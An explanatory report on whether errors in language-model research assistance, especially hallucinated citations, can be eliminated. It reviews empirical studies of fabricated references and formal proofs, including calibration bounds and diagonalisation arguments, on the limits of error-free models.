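# Can errors in language-model research assistance be eliminated?

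## Language models in research and what counts as an error

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by choosing likely pieces one after another. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. Scientists now use them to find and summarise papers, write analysis code and draft manuscripts, and the models make mistakes in all of these tasks. The best-known mistake is the hallucination, a plausible and confidently stated falsehood, such as a reference to an article that does not exist. Researchers disagree about whether developers can remove such errors or only make them rarer. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the words "error" and "eliminate" loosely.

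### How a model writes a reference

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one, rather than as individual letters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

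Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The program writes by picking one token from the distribution, appending it to the text and repeating, a process called sampling. It can take the most probable token every time, but it usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

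In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a 2010 article that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, and gave a journal, volume and page numbers for it. Some of the surnames, the opening of the title and the journal name belong to separate real publications.

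With $q$ for the request, the model's probability for the first three parts of that reference is

$$p(\text{authors}\mid q)\cdot p(\text{year}\mid q,\text{authors})\cdot p(\text{title}\mid q,\text{authors},\text{year})$$

Each factor depends on what the model has already written. If it has written four surnames that never appeared together on a paper, no title can make the citation correct, but one will still be the most probable. The most probable year can also be wrong. Suppose the model gives 20% to 2010, 15% to 2012 and smaller probabilities to other years (these figures are invented). Then 2010 is the best guess, but if the probabilities match the real frequencies, it is wrong four times in five.

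Niimi's results suggest that models do produce years in roughly this way. Niimi checked 100 references generated by a model across twenty areas of computer science. The prompt included an instruction to leave a field blank if unsure. Fifteen references were right in every detail, 68 pointed to a real paper but had something wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the 68, the title was more often right the more citations the paper had (a correlation of 0.60), while the year had almost no relation to citations (0.04). Niimi interprets this as the model drawing a year from the period when the field was active, rather than recalling it as a fact about the paper.

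### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers fit the model to a very large body of text. If $p$ is the distribution of that text and $\hat p$ the model's, pretraining adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

The model does well when it gives high probability to text like the text in the collection. The formula does not measure whether text is true, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no true-or-false labels. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

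In post-training, developers teach the base model to answer questions by training it on examples of good answers, or by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic tests score highly. Unlike the pretraining objective, these rewards can depend on whether an answer is correct.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine openly available models write 108,000 references from memory. The models included a base model and its post-trained sibling. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the base model got every field right in 2.3% of them and the sibling in 3.1%. Another model, further trained on written-out reasoning, got 0.4% fully right, against 2.9% for its ordinary counterpart. These models are fairly small, so the percentages are a poor guide to the products most scientists use today. The comparison between the siblings is more informative, and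 it suggests that post-training, which teaches a model how to answer, adds little to what it can recall.

### What scientists use the models for

Surveys and usage logs show researchers using AI for much the same tasks, though the details differ. Evans (2026), in *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work*, reports a survey by the publisher Elsevier in which 61% used AI to find and summarise new studies, 51% for literature reviews, and 38% each for analysing data and for writing papers. (These are presumably shares of those who use the tools, since only 58% of the researchers had used any for work.) Among 6,215 researchers surveyed in June 2024 at two German research organisations, the most common uses were testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers (Max Planck Society, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, 2025).

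Logs record what people do rather than what they remember doing. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on an academic ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and the sample probably includes few AI sceptics because the scientists had signed up for the plan. At Google, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, drew on 15 million interactions with the company's Gemini models and found that people used them for general analysis, coding and manuscript preparation.

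*Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (Adamidi and Chatzopoulos, 2026) separates literature retrieval (finding and ranking publications) from literature screening (deciding which of them belong in a review). Data extraction follows screening and involves copying sample sizes, doses or effect estimates from each paper. Mathematicians also use models to write proofs, either in ordinary prose or in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step.

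### Kinds of error

Errors in language-model research assistance, such as a wrong date in a summary or a missing paper in a review, have little in common except that someone has to correct them. Most fall into six kinds.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The text asserts something untrue about the world or about a source | A real article with the wrong year |
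| Fabricated citation | The cited work does not exist | The 2010 article on RFM analysis |
| Unsupported citation | The work exists but does not back the claim attached to it | A drug trial cited for an outcome it never measured |
| Faulty inference | A conclusion does not follow from its premises | A proof that assumes what it sets out to show |
| Wrong analysis | Code or statistics compute something other than what the question requires | A script that silently drops patients with missing data |
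| Omission | The output leaves out something the task needed | A review that misses relevant studies |

This report counts a citation of a real paper with the wrong authors as a false statement, because the reader can still find the paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also separates invented papers from real papers with corrupted details. By this definition, Niimi's 68 partly wrong references are false statements, and the 17 that matched nothing are fabricated citations. Both kinds can look normal. The fabricated citations in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) combined surnames from the right field, near-paraphrases of real titles and plausible venues, so each part looked credible and only the combination was false.

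The term "hallucination" covers more than one kind of error in the table. It includes an invented reference and a confident wrong number, but not an omission, since an omission asserts nothing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) show why omissions deserve their own category. They built a question-answering system on a small open model and had scientists judge its answers about papers the scientists had written themselves. They produced a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories, in which correctness and completeness vary separately. One answer correctly named the four measurements that engineers had made on a set of microphones but left out the calibration settings, which the experts considered misleading. When another scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, the system described their properties instead.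 The scientist commented, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

Omissions can also have causes outside the model, such as a missing subscription, which a better model would not supply. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), two AI agents searched for the 102 articles of an existing review on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. They found 82 and 79 with a university library login, and 42 and 15 without it.

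Citation errors existed before AI. *GhostCite* (2026) points to early citation studies that found wrong names, wrong years and non-existent sources in the work of human authors. An error rate of zero is therefore a stricter standard than scholarship met before AI.

### The argument that some errors must remain

The case for permanent error usually takes a short form:

1. Training makes a language model produce probable continuations of text.
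2. A probable continuation can be false.
3. So some of the model's errors are structural: they follow from how it works, and refining the same design will not remove them.

Philosophers who hold that nothing in training ties a model's output to truth defend a strong version of this argument. But each step in the short form needs more support than is given.

Step 1 is true of pretraining almost by definition. To apply to the systems that scientists use, it must also hold after post-training and after developers have attached a search engine or a calculator. Models write one token at a time, but this does not establish the step, because any probability distribution over texts factors into the product given earlier, including one that gives falsehoods no probability. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point when they observe that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The step must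 therefore be about which distribution training produces.

Step 2 is hard to deny as worded, but it is too weak to support the conclusion. If a probable continuation *can* be false, a model could err, but the conclusion is that it will. The argument needs probable continuations to be false regularly, on questions researchers actually ask. This might happen because the training text contains falsehoods. It might also happen with flawless text, because many facts appear in it too rarely to learn, and for that case Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of base models. The step is weakest for heavily cited papers. In Niimi's data, GPT-4.1 reproduced a paper's details more faithfully the more citations the paper had, and above roughly 1,250 citations it reproduced many references almost word for word. Even so, it gave one paper with more than 19,000 citations an invented subtitle.

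The argument depends most on step 3, which assumes that "how it works" describes the whole system and that some false text gets past every later stage. Kalai and colleagues reject the step in this form, holding that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". A defender of the argument can reply that nobody would consult such a program for research. I think the dispute should then be about whether a system can answer widely enough to be useful and still abstain whenever it would have been wrong.

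A "structural" error, meaning one that follows from a model's design, can disappear when the design changes. The miscounted Ds are clearly structural, since they follow from how the model receives text. But DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the name letter by letter and gets the count right.

### Three meanings of "eliminate"

People who say that errors cannot be eliminated and people who say that they can may both be right, because they use the word for different achievements:

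- *Elimination without exception*: the system makes no error on any possible question.
- *Elimination to a threshold*: on the questions people actually ask, the error rate stays below a level chosen in advance.
- *Elimination by checking*: the model may err, but no error passes the checks unnoticed.

If elimination means no errors at all, a single error disproves it, and no finite test can prove it for an open-ended set of questions. Whether errors can be eliminated also depends on whether "I don't know" counts as one. OpenAI maintains both that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine, and that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims are consistent only if abstaining is not a hallucination, which seems right. But if the answer could have been found, abstaining is still an omission for the researcher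 who needed it. The database program above eliminates all false statements, but leaves answerable questions unanswered as a result.

Eliminating errors can mean reducing their rate below a threshold. Whether a model does so has to be measured, and the result depends on the questions as much as on the model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the best model got 10.5% of its references entirely right when asked for five at a time and 8.0% when asked for fifteen on the same topics. OpenAI uses "eliminate" in this sense when it reports that some models come near 100% accuracy on simple tests and "thereby eliminate hallucinations". Accuracy near 100% still allows some errors, and whether it is good enough depends on the use. One wrong entry in a hundred hardly matters in a reading list but could matter a great deal in a table of drug doses.

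If checking eliminates errors, only the model and checker together are free of them. A script that looks up every reference in a bibliographic database, for example, could keep the RFM article out of a manuscript without changing the model. But checkers make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues used a database lookup followed by a second language model with web search, and two experts who reviewed 200 of the resulting labels agreed with 93% of them. Whether a reference exists is also about the easiest thing to check. Code is harder. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, Eisty (2026) examined 527 researchers' accounts of a task they had given to AI. More than half described running the code, which shows that it runs but may show little about whether it computes the right thing. Automated tests and review by a second person were rare.

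Expert readers also miss errors. Of the ten scientists who tested the schema of Martin-Boyle and colleagues on their own papers, only one noticed false citation details before getting a checklist, and only because the mistake was in the scientist's own name. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) documents fabricated references in the scientific literature. Checking also takes up some of the time that the models save. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, the journalist 许 (2026) reports that about 45% of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey said that having to check or correct the answers made them less valuable.

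## Why fitting a model to text produces errors

Pretraining can produce a model that makes false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and Vempala proved this for one class of facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), and Kalai and colleagues generalised the result a year later. Their proofs are the strongest argument that errors follow from how developers train models.

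Pretraining makes a model good at predicting text, but developers then use it to write, and a good predictor can write false sentences. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful even when its owner meant "salad". But a program that writes whole sentences of this kind from the same probabilities will nearly always describe a meal that never happened.

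### Facts that appear only once

The 2024 proof concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, while 572 < 120,523 follows from rules that a model can learn. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only if the training text states it, so its errors depend on how many such facts the text leaves out.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. Suppose a collection contains ten statements of someone's birthday. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are about three different people, each mentioned in a single obituary. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the chance that the next one is about somebody new is about 30%. Ten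 statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method becomes accurate in large collections.

A model that predicts this text well has to leave about 30% of its probability for birthdays it has never seen. It has no information about which dates are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each new person are false, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements. A model that matches the text will rarely write "I don't know" instead, because people who don't know a birthday rarely write a sentence about it.

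The model has to leave that 30% only if it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to claims rather than tokens, so that a model is calibrated if the claims it generates with probability $z$ also have, on average, probability $z$ in real text. Calibration on tokens would be too weak a condition, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two met it and still wrote mostly gibberish.

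In simplified form, their theorem gives a lower bound that holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once, which the later paper calls the singleton rate. Miscalibration is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's probabilities and calibrated ones. The last two terms are usually tiny because most kinds of claim have far more false versions than true ones and training sets are very large. A well-calibrated model therefore hallucinates at roughly the singleton rate or higher.

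The theorem assumes an unchanging world and independent documents, each containing at most one fact and no falsehoods. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala deliberately chose conditions that favor the model, and they expect messier data to lead to more errors.

The proof also needs a more restrictive condition, called regularity. After training, all the claims that the model has not seen must be equally likely to be true. (A relaxed version allows some to be likelier than others, but gives a weaker bound.) People who eat the same lunch in the same place every day break the condition, because a model can learn the habit and predict lunches it never read about. Scientific facts also differ in how predictable they are. A chemist can often estimate a compound's boiling point from similar compounds, but it is hard to infer exactly how many patients a small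 trial enrolled from its other details. The theorem applies to facts like the enrollment number, and it applies to each type of fact separately, so a model's minimum error rate can be high for birthdays and low for another type.

### From judging answers to producing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument from arbitrary facts to errors in general by relating how well a model produces valid outputs to how well it judges whether an output is valid. They proved that a roughly calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must also be bad at producing valid outputs.

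Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of plausible texts, and divide it into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training distribution $p$ gives errors no probability at all. The base model's distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate is the probability it gives to errors:

$$\text{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$$

The validity test, called Is-It-Valid, draws half its items from $p$, so those are all valid. It draws the other half from the errors in $\mathcal{E}$, uniformly at random. The model classifies a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and as an error otherwise. The share of items it misclassifies is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, and random guessing would misclassify half of them on average.

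The theorem relates the two rates:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones. The last term, $\delta$, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It equals $|\hat p(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})|$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all texts above the threshold. This is the gap between the probability that the model gives the set and the set's real frequency.

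The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts as valid. Each makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model gives it a probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, because that is the threshold. So each mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

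**Below the threshold**, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects. Call the whole group below the threshold $\mathcal{B}$. Valid texts make up half the test, so twice the share of such mistakes is $p(\mathcal{B})$, the frequency of this group in real text. The model's own probability for the group must be at least $p(\mathcal{B})-\delta$. Very little of this can go to valid texts, since there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The remainder goes to errors:

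$$\hat p(\mathcal{B}\cap\mathcal{E})\;\ge\;p(\mathcal{B})-\delta-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

Adding the two parts gives the theorem. The second part is the birthday argument again. Real text contains statements that each get too little probability from the model. If the model gives the right total probability to the group they belong to, most of that total must go to false statements.

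The proof concerns the probabilities of complete texts, so it does not depend on writing one token at a time. Nor does the theorem rely on the tempting explanation, mentioned by Kalai and colleagues, that errors arise when a model starts a sentence it cannot truthfully finish, such as one that begins with a person's name and "was born on".

### Why training makes δ small

The bound would be empty if $\delta$ were large, so the argument depends on whether pretraining keeps it small. Kalai and colleagues give a short reason to think that it does. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal{A}$ by a number $s$, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one. The pretraining loss then becomes

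$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)=\mathcal{L}(\hat p)-p(\mathcal{A})\ln s+\ln\bigl(1-\hat p(\mathcal{A})+s\,\hat p(\mathcal{A})\bigr)$$

At $s=1$, where nothing has changed, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})$, which has size $\delta$. If a model gives the group 70% of its probability but the group makes up 60% of real text, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Training to reduce the loss should find this improvement if the model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment.

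Getting a small $\delta$ is also much easier than building a good model. A distribution that gives every plausible text the same probability has $\delta=0$, even though it has learned nothing about the language. The theorem only requires the model's total to be about right at a single threshold, so the model doesn't have to be calibrated everywhere.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 offer some support. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. But Kalai and Vempala point out that choosing among options A to D is different from generating claims, which their theorem covers. Calibration over generated claims is hard to measure because the same claim can be worded in so many ways. For large models, then, the case for a small $\delta$ rests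 more on the slope argument than on direct measurement.

### The bound for birthdays

To get a number out of the theorem, Kalai and colleagues add questions and the option of abstaining. Each question $c$ has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Let $m$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. A question is a singleton if it appears exactly once with an answer among the $N$ training examples, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With at least 99% probability, any learning algorithm then produces a model with

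$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-\varepsilon_N-\delta$$

The sampling term, $\varepsilon_N=(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, shrinks as the number of examples grows.

If the training data never answers a question, the model cannot depend on the answer, so the proof can treat the answer as chosen at random after training instead of before. By then the model has already classified every candidate answer as valid or an error, so on average its classifications are no better than a coin toss. Unseen questions therefore contribute to $2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ an amount roughly equal to the probability of meeting such a question, which Turing's method estimates from the singletons.

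Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons and that the model is perfectly calibrated, so $\text{sr}=0.2$ and $\delta=0$. Each person has 364 wrong dates, which makes the second term $2/364$, or about 0.005. What remains depends on the number of examples:

| Training examples ($N$) | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate | A calibrated model can achieve |
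|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | below zero | 0.241 or less |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 or less |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.189 | 0.200 or less |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the lower bound on the error rate is negative and so gives no information. The bound is only about 8% with a million examples, and close to the full singleton rate of 20% with a billion. The common summary that a model must hallucinate at least as often as the singleton rate is therefore accurate only for very large collections.

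The last column comes from the other half of the theorem, which describes a calibrated model whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate. This model memorises every birthday it has seen. For anyone else, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. The lower bound on the error rate of calibrated models therefore can't be much above the singleton rate.

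The example also shows where the errors fall. The memorising model is never wrong about Einstein, but when it gives a date for a person it has not seen, it is wrong 364 times in 365, so an average of 20% describes neither case. A historian who asks only about obscure people would get almost only wrong dates, while someone who asks about Nobel laureates might not notice a problem. Kalai and colleagues assume that people ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails.

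### Patterns that a model fits badly

Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. The training text may contain a perfectly clear pattern that the model cannot represent, or could represent but has not learned. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Take two sentences to complete:

- "She lost it and was completely out of..."
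- "He lost it and was completely out of..."

The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The trigram model bases its prediction on only "out of" in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities after both. If it writes "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong in 30% of the sentences about her and 70% of those about him, an average of 50%. Any other split gives the same average. More training text would not help, but a model that takes in more of the sentence would.

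The validity theorem also covers such cases. Let $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given design can reach, using any threshold. Since $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can't be lower than this, substituting $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ for it gives a lower bound on the error rate of every model of that design. DeepSeek-V3's miscounted Ds are an example, since spelling is a rule rather than an arbitrary fact.

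Kalai and colleagues list further causes. Training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. A prompt can also differ from anything in the training text. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may answer as if it had been asked a more familiar question. Some problems, such as breaking a good cipher, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

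A better model design can fix errors caused by a badly fitted pattern, but it cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the training text, and a calibrated base model will still make up some of those birthdays. Only this second kind of error is structural in the strong sense that no improvement to the model removes it while pretraining stays the same.

### Why the singleton bound does not explain invented references

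Fabricated citations are the errors that researchers know best, but Kalai and Vempala conclude that pretraining does not force models to invent references, because references rarely appear only once in the training data. A reference looks like an arbitrary fact, since nobody can deduce an article's page numbers, but even a paper that nobody cites tends to be listed on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several indexes. The exceptions are very recent papers, perhaps those published within the last day.

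They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause instead. A model may have far more parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to store everything else the model has learned. In the later paper's terms, this is a badly fitted pattern rather than a missing fact. Limited capacity would also justify letting a model look up references in a database while it writes, even if the database contained only the training text.

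Niimi's results fit this explanation. The memorising model needs to see a reference only once, but a real model apparently needs a great deal of repetition, since GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word only above roughly 1,250 citations. Limited capacity could explain this, but so could a training procedure that learns too little from each repetition. In either case, better models should invent fewer references from memory, and the theorem does not imply a minimum rate that would prevent this.

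The singleton bound may matter more for errors about what a paper contains than for errors about whether it exists. A trial's title can appear on fifty web pages while the number of patients who dropped out of its second arm appears only in the paper. A scientist who asks a model to recall that number is asking for a singleton, or for a fact that the training text never included. Kalai and Vempala don't discuss this point, but it follows from applying their bound to each type of fact separately.

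The bound does not apply in the same way if the scientist includes the paper in the model's input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, because a program that can detect a mismatch between the output and the document can also discard the output. Models do misreport such documents, but for reasons other than singletons.

### How a model can avoid the errors

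Some models make no errors, so the theorem's lower bound on the error rate cannot be positive for them. One example is a model that always writes "I don't know". Suppose 1% of the training text consists of that phrase. The model gives the phrase a probability of 100%, so $\delta$ is 0.99. It rejects every other valid text, so $2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is also 0.99. These terms cancel, and the bound is zero or slightly below.

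A second model makes no errors because it only repeats randomly chosen training documents word for word. It gives no probability to anything new, but new things keep appearing in real text at about the singleton rate. If false texts outnumber the training documents, the model's $\delta$ is therefore about equal to the singleton rate, and the bound again vanishes.

Both models are useless for research, but they show the theorem's limits. It rules out a base model that predicts text well, covers facts too rare to learn and makes no errors. A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration, and Kalai and Vempala say the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. They see the result as a reason for post-training, which tends to reduce both hallucination rates and calibration.

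Giving up calibration does not guarantee fewer errors. As $\delta$ grows, the floor drops, but the model may stay well above it. A model could also become badly calibrated by growing more confident in its wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues write that later training should ideally remove the errors left by pretraining, but does not fully succeed because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

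### A test with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by building training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. These models are so simple that the researchers could train thousands. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and consisted of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year.

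They copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts very many copies and most facts few. By changing the shape of this distribution, they could move the singleton rate from near 0% to near 100%. They trained each model on 10,000 statements sampled from the copied facts, then had it generate 10,000 of its own. A generated statement counted as a hallucination if it was not in the list of true facts.

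The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when there were no singletons to about 50% when every fact was a singleton. A hallucination rate of half the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singletons. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied between kinds of model and data, and they used the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect rather than trying to confirm the formula's exact values.

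A bigram model also fits film data poorly. It generates the year from the genre alone, so it can attach the year of one comedy to the director of another. A high singleton rate means the training set contains many different films, which gives the model more chances to mix them up. Some of the rise is therefore probably due to the model's poor fit. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer context hallucinated less but showed the same relationship, which suggests that poor fit is not the whole explanation.

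They then fine-tuned transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on short biographies. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower.

In their more striking experiment, Miao and Kearns deliberately made calibration worse by repeating a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%. This makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts and shifts probability towards them, away from combinations it has never seen. (Repeating every example equally would change nothing in a bigram model, because all the counts would grow by the same factor.) Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in 6 of the 8 configurations they tried. The models had learned no new facts, so the result supports the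 idea that calibration causes some of the errors.

Developers work hard to remove duplicates from training text, but Miao and Kearns argue that some repetition may be worth keeping. However, 40% was the best case, and fine-tuning on biographies differs greatly from pretraining on much of the web. The reviewers also include an "A.K." of OpenAI and an "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, presumably Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory being tested.

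## Proofs that no model can answer everything correctly

The singleton bound applies only to calibrated models and to facts too rare to learn. Other proofs, from the theory of computation, need neither condition. They treat a model as a program that turns input text into output text, however developers built or trained it. Their conclusions therefore do not depend on next-token prediction, and they apply to calculators and future designs as well as today's chatbots.

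### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They imagine a world in which each question has exactly one correct answer, and in which a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong. Put the models in a numbered list, do the same with the questions, and write each model's answers in a row. In this invented example the answers are numbers:

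| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | **5** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | **0** |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Adding 1 to each bold answer gives the correct answers in the bottom row, so model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 is wrong on question 1, and so on down the infinite list. More training does not help, because the list contains every model at every stage of its training.

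A small change to the proof makes each model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question 5, for example, now has to differ from the answers of models 0 to 5. Such an answer always exists because there are infinitely many possible answers. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and every later question.

The proof requires a list that a computer could generate. One such list contains the models that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues count all existing models among them. But a computer that can generate the list can also compute the bottom row, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version, in which all programs make errors when measured against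 a single truth. No program can compute that truth, since such a program would be a model without errors.

So Xu and colleagues rule out a universal learner, a training procedure that yields an error-free model whatever the truth is. But researchers want answers about one world, whose facts were not chosen to contradict a model. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, so hallucination must occur in the real world too. This follows only if the real world contains questions as hard as the constructed ones. They offer some candidates, such as listing every string of $n$ characters over a two-character alphabet, which for $n=50$ means listing more than a quadrillion strings.

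In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts the proof but finds it too broad to explain particular errors, and he adds that models also fail on simple requests. A limit on all programs cannot explain why a model invents a reference, for example, because an ordinary database program can tell whether a reference is in its index.

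### Questions that no program can settle

The halting problem, which arises naturally rather than being constructed for a proof, is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The decider would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

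Some questions in mathematics take this form. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. It would run forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* that every model must fail on infinitely many such questions. If a model failed on only finitely many programs, someone could store the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest. The combination would answer every such question correctly, which Turing proved no program can do.

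However, the failures that the halting problem makes unavoidable can all be omissions rather than false statements. For example, a program could run the given code for an hour, report "it stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise write "I don't know". It would never make a false statement, though it would leave infinitely many questions unanswered. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers even one unseen question will be wrong in some possible world. That is true, but such a model need not be wrong in the actual world, and the one-hour program never is.

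Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the halting problem:

1. A language model can simulate any computer program.
2. So no general method can predict whether a model will stop writing.
3. So a model cannot know in advance what it will write.
4. So it cannot check its output beforehand, and it may write anything, including falsehoods.

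The first two steps hold for a model with unlimited memory and output, but deployed models have a maximum output length, so they always stop. The last step fails even for the idealised model. No method can predict what every program will do, but some programs are easy to predict. For example, a program that always prints "I don't know" will never print a false birthday. A system can also check a text before showing it to anyone.

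Banerjee and colleagues also claim that no fact-checker can remove every hallucination. Their proof compares a model's output with that of an ideal model and counts even a one-character difference as a hallucination. By this definition, "Paris" and "It is Paris" cannot both be right answers to the same question. The proof is about reproducing an exact text, which researchers rarely need from a fact-checker.

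### Infinitely many failures can still be rare

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from a diagonal proof that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The proof does not support this, because it does not account for how often people ask the questions that a model gets wrong. Suzuki and colleagues point out that an infinite set of questions can have an arbitrarily small probability.

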